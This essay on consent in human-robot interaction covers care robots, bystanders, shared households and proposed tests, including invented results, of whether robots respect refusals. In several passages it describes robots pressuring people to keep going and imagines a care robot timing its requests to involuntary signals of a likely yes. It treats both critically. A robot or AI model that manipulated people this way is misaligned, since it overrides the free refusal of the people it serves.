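The philosopher John Danaher thinks it is worse for a robot to hide an ability than to pretend to have one, because people who overestimate a robot will at most be too careful. Berzuk and colleagues disagree, since these people may also trust the robot too much. Their objection is persuasive for care robots, because a resident who believes the robot will catch her may try to stand up without help.

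They also argue that even a well-informed person may not decide freely. Their main evidence is an experiment by Geiskkovitch and colleagues, who gave people menial tasks and told them they could quit at any time. When participants tried to quit, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some said they continued because they believed the robot could not respond to anything unexpected. They felt social pressure from it, as they might from a person, but did not think they could reason with it. In another study, a robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script that matched their cultural background.

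People also obey human experimenters, so the obedience study does not show that robots exert more pressure than humans do. Participants who put up with a dull task might still have refused to let the robot undress them. Over time, people might get better at refusing a robot they see every day, or they might grow attached to it and find refusing harder. In a systematic review, *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) call for studies that go beyond short laboratory tasks.

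The experiment shows that telling people once that they may stop is not enough. A robot that asks for consent should accept the first refusal and never urge the person to reconsider.

### Signals that people cannot control

A robot can also learn more about a person than she can learn about it. In *Dances with Robots*, Hone (2026) gives the examples of pupil dilation, skin conductance and bodily changes visible in infrared images. People are mostly unaware of these signals in themselves, and another person would not notice most of them.

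Hone sees little wrong with robots reading signals people send deliberately, or automatic signals that regulate whose turn it is to speak. She is more worried about automatic cues that predict how a negotiation or an attempt at persuasion will turn out, and about involuntary signs of someone's mental or physical state.

The EU's AI Act regulates systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as happiness from a smile, but not systems that only detect an obvious expression like the smile itself. Hone argues that a robot could therefore escape the rules by responding to smiles in whatever way gets results, without ever labelling an emotion. She wants regulators to look at what a system uses the signals for.

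A care robot could learn which involuntary signals come before a yes and wait for them before asking the resident about something she usually refuses. Her answer would look like any other yes in the robot's records. Banning the robot from reading such signals would prevent this, but it would also stop the robot from noticing that she is in pain. A reasonable compromise is to let it use these signals to pause or stop, but not to choose when or how to ask.

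That compromise requires the robot to keep watching her. Lintvedt (2024), in *Under the Robot's Gaze*, argues that robots' constant sensing gives them disciplinary power over people. A resident who never knows when the robot is observing her may start to behave as she thinks it expects, which makes her agreement less voluntary, so she should have times when its sensors are off.

### How much a person has to understand

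Complexity alone does not make consent impossible. Patients agree to operations without understanding much surgery, so the law requires surgeons to explain what matters to the decision. Berzuk and colleagues themselves note that the standard of informed consent arose in medicine and research because ordinary people could not follow these subjects without an explanation.

How much someone has to understand also depends on what she is agreeing to. One slide in Lintvedt's 2022 talk read, "Consent from whom; how; and to what?" To let a robot hold out a sleeve, the resident needs to know that it is a robot, what it is about to do and that it will stop if she tells it to. She doesn't need to know how its software works. To agree to have the robot in her room for a year, she also needs to know what it records, who sees the recordings, what it infers about her and how updates might change it. Lintvedt's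 argument is much stronger for the year-long agreement than for help with a sleeve.

Berzuk and colleagues suggest that designers could limit the mismatch between a robot's appearance and its abilities to matters that have little bearing on the decision to consent. A robot that looks friendlier than it is may do little harm when it holds out a sleeve, but a camera hidden behind its closed eyes would be harmful.

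The distinction fails if the simple act includes something the person doesn't know about. If the robot records video while it helps with the blouse, the resident's yes to the help does not cover the video. Saying yes to many simple acts, such as help with a sleeve or a cup of tea, also doesn't amount to agreeing to live with the robot. Designers should switch off whatever the simple act doesn't need, and the care home should find a separate justification for anything left that the yes doesn't cover. That justification need not be consent, since Haklidir notes that the GDPR also allows the processing of sensitive data on other grounds, such as a person's vital interests.

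The doubts about informed consent also don't apply to refusals, because the resident doesn't need to understand the robot to refuse it. If the care home decided that consent was impossible and stopped asking, she would lose the chance to say no, which still protects her. A better response to Lintvedt's argument is to keep asking and add limits that apply whatever people agree to, such as a ban on recording in bathrooms.

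### RoboConsent

In *Reimagining Informed Consent in Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosén and Geiskkovitch (2025) introduce RoboConsent, a framework for improving how robot designers and operators obtain consent. They report criticism that current practice overlooks the social, psychological and embodied complexities of dealing with a robot. Humanlike designs can give people the wrong expectations, which may lead to deception, too much trust or psychological harm.

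RoboConsent is meant to make the consent process more transparent and more centred on the user. Kataoka (2025), in *Rethinking trust and consent in human-robot interactions*, reported that Rosén was using the framework in empirical studies of how to design and evaluate informed consent, but gave no results. So it is too early to say whether RoboConsent helps people understand robots better or refuse them more easily.

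The focus on expectations is promising. Rosén told Kataoka that people base their knowledge of social robots on science fiction films and media coverage. A standard consent form can't correct a belief its writer didn't anticipate. Staff could instead ask a new resident what she thinks the robot can do and correct any mistakes. They could then let her practise stopping it during an unimportant task, such as carrying a cushion. Practice might help with the problem in the obedience study, because she would have seen the robot stop when she told it to.

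### The robot vacuum cleaner and other people

A bystander is someone who is affected by a robot but neither owns it nor chose to use it. Sarathy and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner sets the cleaning times to suit the rest of the household. The vacuum may still encounter people who never agreed to its use, and Sarathy and colleagues ask whether it can assume these people's apparent or presumed consent.

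A visitor's consent to a robot vacuum's noise, or to a gentle bump against a shoe, can usually be presumed, because most visitors would not mind and can see the machine coming. Consent to appear in pictures from the vacuum's camera is harder to presume, because the visitor may not know that it has one.

Information about bystanders can also leave the home. *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments* (Ulsmåg et al., 2024) studied what private information an eavesdropper could learn from an iRobot Roomba i7. If the owner runs the vacuum only when her flatmate is out, its cleaning times alone could reveal the flatmate's routine.

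Manufacturers of similar devices do little about this. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) analysed the privacy policies of 20 video doorbells and smart cameras. Some vendors acknowledged bystanders, but only in disclaimers that shifted the ethical responsibility to the device's owner. The owner may not know everything the device collects, so she may be unable to inform her visitors properly.

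Bystanders can also affect the user's consent. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) deals with robot tutors that give critical feedback in front of other people. A pupil may welcome a robot's corrections to his pronunciation in private but not in front of his classmates. The paper cites a scoping review, *Bystander Privacy Implications of Robots in Everyday Spaces*.

### Why the owner cannot answer for everyone

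When people consent, they give up a claim of their own. A robot vacuum's owner can let it clean her carpet, but she can't let it film her visitor or suck up the visitor's scarf, because the visitor's body and scarf are not hers. Formal models that assign each resource a single owner work for the scarf, but they have trouble with a living room that three flatmates share.

The owner's permission isn't always enough when a robot affects other people in the home. The best argument for relying on it is that visitors who dislike the robot can leave, so those who stay have accepted it. This is fairly convincing for a noisy vacuum, but visitors can't object to a camera they don't know about. Leaving is also hard for a child who lives there, a tenant who has paid the rent, or a domestic worker who might lose the job.

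*Consenting to Internet of Things Across Different Social Settings* (2021) discusses the same problem with connected devices, such as a baby monitor that films anyone who walks past. It raises the question of whether a guest, employee or passer-by who refuses the data collection can still enter the building. If not, an employee's agreement is hardly voluntary.

The resident's roommate is in a worse position, because she would have to leave her own bedroom. The care home cannot treat the resident's yes as hers too. If the roommate also has dementia, the care home has to go through the four conditions again for her.

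### Combining several people's answers

A robot that asked everybody about everything and acted only if they all agreed would often be unable to act. If each of six guests at a party has a 90% chance of agreeing, and their answers are independent, all six will agree only 53% of the time.

The robot first has to work out whom to ask. *RobotValues* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, requires each test scene to list everyone the robot's decision materially affects, but not people who merely belong to the household. By that standard, a robot about to vacuum the hall need not ask a flatmate who is away for the week, unless her parcels are on the floor.

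How to combine the answers depends on the action:

- **If it affects one person's body or belongings**, only that person's answer counts. Five guests can't agree on behalf of the sixth that the robot may take her coat.
- **If the robot can leave out anyone who refuses**, each person can decide separately. For example, it could photograph only the guests who want to be in the picture.
- **If it affects everybody at once**, as noise does, the people there need a shared rule, such as no vacuuming while the baby is asleep. Someone who would suffer much more than the others should have more say.

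Designers can often turn a shared decision into separate ones. For example, a robot vacuum that navigates by touch instead of with a camera does not film anyone, so a visitor who hates cameras does not need to argue with the owner about running it.

Leaving someone out of the recordings may not be enough to protect their privacy, however. *Privacy Beyond Data* (Grabler and Köszegi, 2025), a review of research on robots in elderly care, treats privacy as having several dimensions. Even if the robot never stores a picture of the roommate, she may not want it standing beside her bed while she undresses. The robot would then have to leave the room or wait behind a curtain.

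Robots that share tasks can easily lose track of whose permission they need. In one of Haklidir's scenarios, a resident tells a home hub to "keep the house tidy". The hub assigns the kitchen to a cleaning robot and tells it to arrange with a delivery robot to throw out expired items. Haklidir's framework would stop the disposal and show the resident a list of the items. In a shared flat, the robots should also ask whoever bought them.

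Recording people's answers protects them only if the software acts on those answers. *EREBOTS 4.0* (2026) describes a framework for conversational assistants that stores consent flags and passes them to the application, but no part of its code blocks an operation when consent is missing. A robot built this way could film a visitor even though it had stored her refusal. The problem is harder when one program hands a task to another that runs elsewhere, because the consent decision has to be sent with the request, and the protocol that EREBOTS uses has no field for it. If a home hub requested an outside cleaning robot through such a protocol, the robot would not receive the visitor's refusal with the request.

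## Testing whether a robot respects consent

A care home choosing a robot needs to know how often it touches residents who have refused, and how quickly it stops when a resident pulls away. Researchers have run many experiments on robot touch, but most measured what people think of the robot.

### Ratings of robots that touch people

In *Observing Robot Touch in Context*, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) showed 332 people one of eight short videos each. In every video, somebody types at a computer, the screen goes black, and a PR2 (a large robot with two arms) comments on the problem. The videos differed in whether the comment was reassuring or critical, whether the person was a man or a woman, and whether the robot touched the person's back.

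Viewers then rated 12 statements about the robot from 1 to 5. Touch slightly improved their ratings of qualities such as its fairness, accounting for about 5% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Their confidence in its skills averaged 3.92 when the robot touched the man and 3.28 when it didn't. For the woman, the averages were 3.69 with touch and 3.79 without.

The viewers had agreed to take a survey, and the videos did not vary whether the person at the computer was willing to be touched. The robot never announced the touch. Arnold and Scheutz note that earlier laboratory studies often announced it because of "difficulties of consent", and that this made the touch less spontaneous. Their survey also asked about the robot's qualities, not the touch, so a viewer who found the touch presumptuous could not say so directly.

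In *A Touching Connection*, Law, Malle and Scheutz used similar videos and asked about both. In their first study, with 538 viewers, a touch on the shoulder raised average trust in the robot from 4.30 to 4.63 on a scale from 0 to 7. It also made the robot's behaviour seem more comforting (4.10 against 2.95) and perhaps slightly more inappropriate (2.82 against 2.52). In their third study, touch lowered trust from 4.59 to 4.06 among viewers who had read that the robot's makers designed it either to please customers or to speed up data entry.

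That drop came almost entirely from viewers who had not first seen a picture of the robot and the woman shaking hands. Perhaps one accepted touch makes the next more acceptable. But in the second study, where all 51 viewers saw the handshake, the touch still made the robot's behaviour seem more inappropriate (3.24 against 1.87). Law and colleagues did not vary consent either, but their results show that measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring consent, because a touch can make people trust a robot more even if they consider it inappropriate.

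Claure, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Using Expectancy Violations Theory to Understand Robot Touch Interpretation*, ran an online study with 142 participants. The robot touched someone either after an error or without one, and it had either an animated face or a blank screen. Participants rated the blank-screen robot's touch more positively after an error. An error gives the robot an obvious reason to reassure someone, but it doesn't show that the person wants reassurance, and the study did not vary whether they did.

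### Asking before one touch but not the other

Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022) came closer to varying consent in *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, apparently without meaning to. Their 163 participants watched videos of a robot taking a patient's temperature and comforting him about his migraines. Those who saw the robot touch him rated how appropriate the touch was from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.32 for holding his wrist to take his temperature and 4.50 for patting his arm to comfort him.

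Before taking the patient's temperature, the robot explained what it would do and asked him to extend his arm, but it patted him without asking. The difference in ratings could therefore come from the purpose of the touch, the patient's consent, or both.

Mazursky and colleagues describe an earlier experiment which suggests that the purpose of a touch matters by itself. Chen and colleagues had a robot wipe participants' arms and told some that it was cleaning the arm and others that it was comforting them. The movement was the same, but people preferred the cleaning. They also responded less favourably when the robot announced the touch beforehand, possibly because the announcement startled them. This is weak evidence against asking permission, because announcing a touch does not invite the person to refuse it.

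In a live laboratory study, *The persuasive power of robot touch*, a small NAO robot advised students and touched some of them on the back of the hand. All the students had consented in writing to take part, and the study treated enrolment as consent. According to Neuroscience News' *A Touch From a Conversing Robot Is Linked to Positive Emotional State*, the students it touched were in a better mood afterwards but did not rate the robot more highly. The touch also affected whether students complied with a request, and the researchers suggest using this effect to persuade people to exercise. A robot that touches someone before asking for consent might get a yes it would not otherwise have got, so in a test of consent it should not touch anyone until they have answered.

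### Comfort ratings for 37 body regions

In *PrioriTouch*, Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied robots that touch several parts of a person's body at once, for example while washing someone in bed. They asked 98 people, many of whom had disabilities or limited mobility, how comfortable they would be with a robot touching 37 regions of the body to give practical help, respond to an emergency or show sympathy. For practical help, participants mostly chose the arms, hands and back, and rarely chose the buttocks or genitals.

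The researchers used these answers to set a force limit for each region:

limit = 0.7 × force at which pain begins × (how often people chose the region ÷ how often they chose the most popular one)

Suppose that pain begins at 100 newtons in a region that people chose half as often as the most popular one. The robot's force limit there is then 0.7 × 100 × 0.5 = 35 newtons. If the person says "my stomach hurts a bit", the robot lowers the limit for the abdomen and moves away. It then learns in a simulation which limits to put first when it can't satisfy them all, and goes back to washing. In a trial with eight people who had no visible mobility limitations, seven preferred this method to a simpler one.

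Madan and colleagues measured people's comfort with touch but assumed their consent without measuring it. Where people are reluctant to be touched, the formula lowers the force the robot may use. In the example above, the robot may still press with 7 newtons on a region that people chose a tenth as often as the most popular one. Most people who did not choose that region presumably wanted no touch there at all. The feedback format also gives them no way to refuse touch, because a comment can only request a small or large increase or decrease in force. A designer could add a list of regions that a particular person has ruled out, and have the robot check it before applying any force limit.

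### Walking arm in arm with a robot

In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), 24 healthy people aged 68 to 88 walked along a hospital corridor with a TIAGo Pro robot. Each tried four ways of walking with it, in random order.

| Contact | Average rating out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Forearm resting on the robot's forearm | 8.9 |
| No contact | 8.6 |
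| Hand on the robot's wrist | 8.5 |
| Arms linked | 7.4 |

Skin conductance suggested slightly more stress when participants linked arms with the robot or rested a forearm on it than when they walked without contact. The way of walking that people liked best was therefore also one of the more stressful, so a researcher who relied on only one of these measures could misjudge how people felt.

The robot sensibly held out its arm, invited the person to take it, and waited until they did, so the person made the contact and could let go. But everyone had consented at enrolment to a study that included all four conditions, and the procedure had no step for someone who declined. Leven and colleagues mention a smaller nursing-home study by Piezzo and Suzuki that let people choose whether to touch the robot. Three of its four participants walked without touching it. Four people are too few to estimate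 how often others would refuse, but the study shows that refusals can occur when researchers allow them.

### The 2019 proposals

Sarathy and colleagues proposed using consent as an independent variable, a factor the experimenter deliberately changes. In the temperature experiment, the robot would ask before the comforting pat in some videos and take the temperature without asking in others. If asking raised the rating of the pat from 4.5 to about 7, consent would explain most of the apparent effect of purpose.

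They also suggested using questionnaires to ask people when a behaviour they like would become unwelcome, and when one they dislike would become acceptable. This would add only a question or two. Researchers could use the answers to choose which settings to test next, but the answers would be incomplete, because people often don't think of a prohibition until they see someone break it.

Another proposal is to repeat important earlier experiments, including those on the direction from which a robot approaches a person. Earlier work had also linked eye contact to trust, but Sarathy and colleagues point out that a long, unwelcome look can damage trust, and that people accept eye contact less readily when a conversation is embarrassing. A repeat experiment could have half the participants invite the robot to talk and have the robot interrupt the other half. Results that held in both groups would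 be stronger than the original ones.

Finally, they want researchers to state their experiments' assumptions about the setting and about consent, and peer reviewers to question them about these assumptions. They add that people's attitudes to consent could bias results, as gender can. Leven and colleagues, for instance, recruited participants from the centre's earlier studies, and just over half had already used a robot. People who avoid robots might have refused the arm more often.

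Consent is harder to vary in an experiment than a robot's voice or face. An experimenter can tell a volunteer to say "no", but can't make the volunteer mind what happens next. If the volunteer does mind, the experimenter shouldn't let the robot touch them for the sake of the experiment. Researchers are still discussing how to deal with these problems. Somabotics' *Press, PR & Media* (2026) reports that 25 people attended a workshop on methods for studying robot touch at that year's HRI conference, and that the workshop's topics included consent.

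### A test with real meals

Clearing a plate is a suitable test because a diner can really want to keep the plate, but losing it does little harm. In the test proposed here, participants eat food they have chosen, and a robot comes to clear it away. They eat in one of three settings: a restaurant with table service, a canteen where people normally clear their own trays, or a staff room where people eat from their own lunchboxes.

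| What the diner does | Restaurant | Canteen | Staff room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "You can take this" | Take | Take | Take |
| Lays the cutlery together and pushes the food away | Take | Ask | Leave |
| Puts down the fork to talk | Wait | Wait | Leave |
| Says "Leave that, please" | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| Nods, then grabs the plate or box | Stop | Stop | Stop |

A robot that takes food whenever the cutlery is together would do well in the restaurant but would wrongly take people's lunchboxes in the staff room. A robot that has learned only that waiters clear plates would fail when a restaurant customer says "Leave that, please". The researchers can tell these two faults apart by testing each signal in both settings.

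The researchers also need to know what each diner wants. Just before the robot approaches, the diner could press one of two hidden buttons to record whether they are willing to give up their food. Asking afterwards would be simpler but less reliable, because someone who has just lost a plate may decide that they had finished anyway. The diner then behaves naturally in some trials and follows instructions on a card in others. The cards should match the diner's recorded answer, so that only people who want to keep their food are told to refuse.

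People may disagree with the table of correct responses. Before the test, the researchers should show videos of all 15 combinations to people who regularly eat in such places and ask what the robot should do. If they disagree about a combination, asking the diner should count as the robot's correct response, unless the diner has already refused.

The same design would work for a robot that takes coats. The three settings could be a guest arriving, a guest sitting with a coat over the chair, and a guest about to leave.

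### Why 90% accuracy can hide the worst mistakes

The test should report at least four measures.

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without consent | Times the robot took food when neither the diner nor custom permitted it | All trials without permission |
| Needless questions | Times it asked although permission was already clear | All trials with clear permission |
| Missed refusals | Times it took the food or asked again after a refusal | All refusals |
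| Time to stop | Seconds from the start of an objection until the robot's hand stops | All trials in which the diner changes their mind |

A robot that never moved would do perfectly on the first three, so the researchers should also count how often it fails to take food that someone has asked it to take.

The following results are invented. Two robots each complete 100 trials. In 70 trials the diner clearly permits the robot to take the food, in 20 the diner gives no clear sign, and in 10 the diner refuses. When there is no clear sign, the robot is correct to ask.

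| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear permission (70 trials) | Takes 70 | Takes 60, asks in 10 |
| No clear sign (20 trials) | Takes 4, asks in 16 | Asks in 20 |
| Refusal (10 trials) | Takes 6, leaves 4 | Leaves 10 |
| **Accuracy** | **90%** | **90%** |
| Acts without consent | 10 of 30 (33%) | 0 of 30 |
| Missed refusals | 6 of 10 (60%) | 0 of 10 |
| Needless questions | 0 of 70 | 10 of 70 (14%) |

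Both robots respond correctly in 90 trials, but Robot A ignores most refusals, while Robot B only asks some unnecessary questions. Using the penalties from the earlier plate example (10 for taking wanted food, 0.5 for a question), the penalties total 60 for Robot A's six missed refusals and 5 for Robot B's ten unnecessary questions.

Accuracy is even more misleading when refusals are rare. If 95 out of 100 restaurant customers are willing to have their plates taken, a robot that takes every plate is 95% accurate but misses every refusal. Testers should therefore include many more refusals than a robot would meet at work, and report the rate of refusals separately.

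Ten refusals are also too few to show that Robot B is safe. A robot that misses a quarter of all refusals would have about a 6% chance of recognizing ten in a row. To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%, the researchers would need about 300 refusals with no misses. These should come from many people, because a robot that recognizes one person's refusal 300 times may not recognize anyone else's.

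Averages can also hide slow stops. Suppose five diners change their minds and the robot stops after 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 4 seconds. The mean is 1.2 seconds and the median is 0.5, but the robot has probably taken the fifth diner's plate off the table before it stops. Researchers should therefore report the slowest time as well. If the robot doesn't stop at all, they should count the trial as a missed refusal, because leaving it out would make the average look better.

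### Videos and live trials

Videos let researchers show a robot ignoring a refusal without wronging a participant. They are also cheap, and they show every participant the same robot behavior. Li and Seifi used videos in *A Video-Based Crowdsourcing Study on User Perceptions of Physically Assistive Robots* (2025) partly because laboratory studies are hard to scale up.

However, people may judge a robot differently when they meet it than when they watch it. Law and colleagues describe research on robots that give instructions. People who watched a video preferred a robot that hedged its commands, while people who dealt with the robot in person preferred a direct one. Someone watching a stranger lose a plate may likewise be more or less forgiving than the stranger.

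Videos also can't be used to test whether a robot can recognise a refusal, because the researchers decide what it does. Arnold and Scheutz, for example, operated their PR2 by remote control. Live studies can have the same limitation, as in the walking study, where an experimenter followed two metres behind and steered the robot. Videos are useful for finding out what people think a robot should do, but the robot itself has to be tested live, making its own decisions. An operator should still be able to stop it in an emergency, and the researchers should count each stop as a failure by the robot.

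A live study can test people without enrolling them. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a robot called out to passers-by who did not know they were in an experiment, while the experimenter sat nearby with his back to them, looking like a student at work. People could refuse the robot as they would in ordinary life, and according to the paper's full title, they rejected its free gifts because they inferred bad intentions. This method suits offers that people can walk away from. It would be wrong to use it for touch or for taking people's belongings, because a mistake by the robot would affect someone who had never agreed to that risk.

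### Perceived appropriateness

Outside the laboratory, a robot has to judge from people's reactions whether it has made a mistake. In *Perceived Appropriateness*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, Zhou (2025) studied this for robots that move among people. The title refers to a person's own view of whether the robot's behaviour is appropriate. Zhou observed people meeting a robot in public and found that they expected it to adapt more in narrow spaces.

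Zhou then had a robot behave in better and worse ways in narrow spaces and recorded people's movements, emotions and attention. Without the data on emotion and attention, software recognised how appropriate people found the robot's behaviour with 63% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 68% when algorithms estimated emotion and attention, and to 79% when participants reported these themselves. A working robot would usually have only the estimates, so 68% is the more realistic figure. Like any single accuracy figure, it doesn't show how often the software missed behaviour that people found inappropriate.

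Perceived appropriateness differs from consent. A diner who left their cutlery in the finished position may find it appropriate for a robot to take their plate, even though they wanted to keep it. Another may agree to give up the plate and then dislike how the robot leans across the table. In the test with real meals, participants should therefore rate appropriateness after each trial, as well as pressing the button before it. If they were unwilling but found the robot's behaviour appropriate, the robot probably made an understandable mistake about what they wanted. If they were willing but found it inappropriate, the designer should look at how the robot moves or speaks.

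Zhou also asked how a robot should correct itself in a narrow space. People strongly preferred it to move aside and stop, whatever it had done wrong. That is a good default for a robot blocking a corridor, but a robot waiter that has wrongly taken someone's plate should put it back first, because moving aside while still holding it would make the mistake worse.
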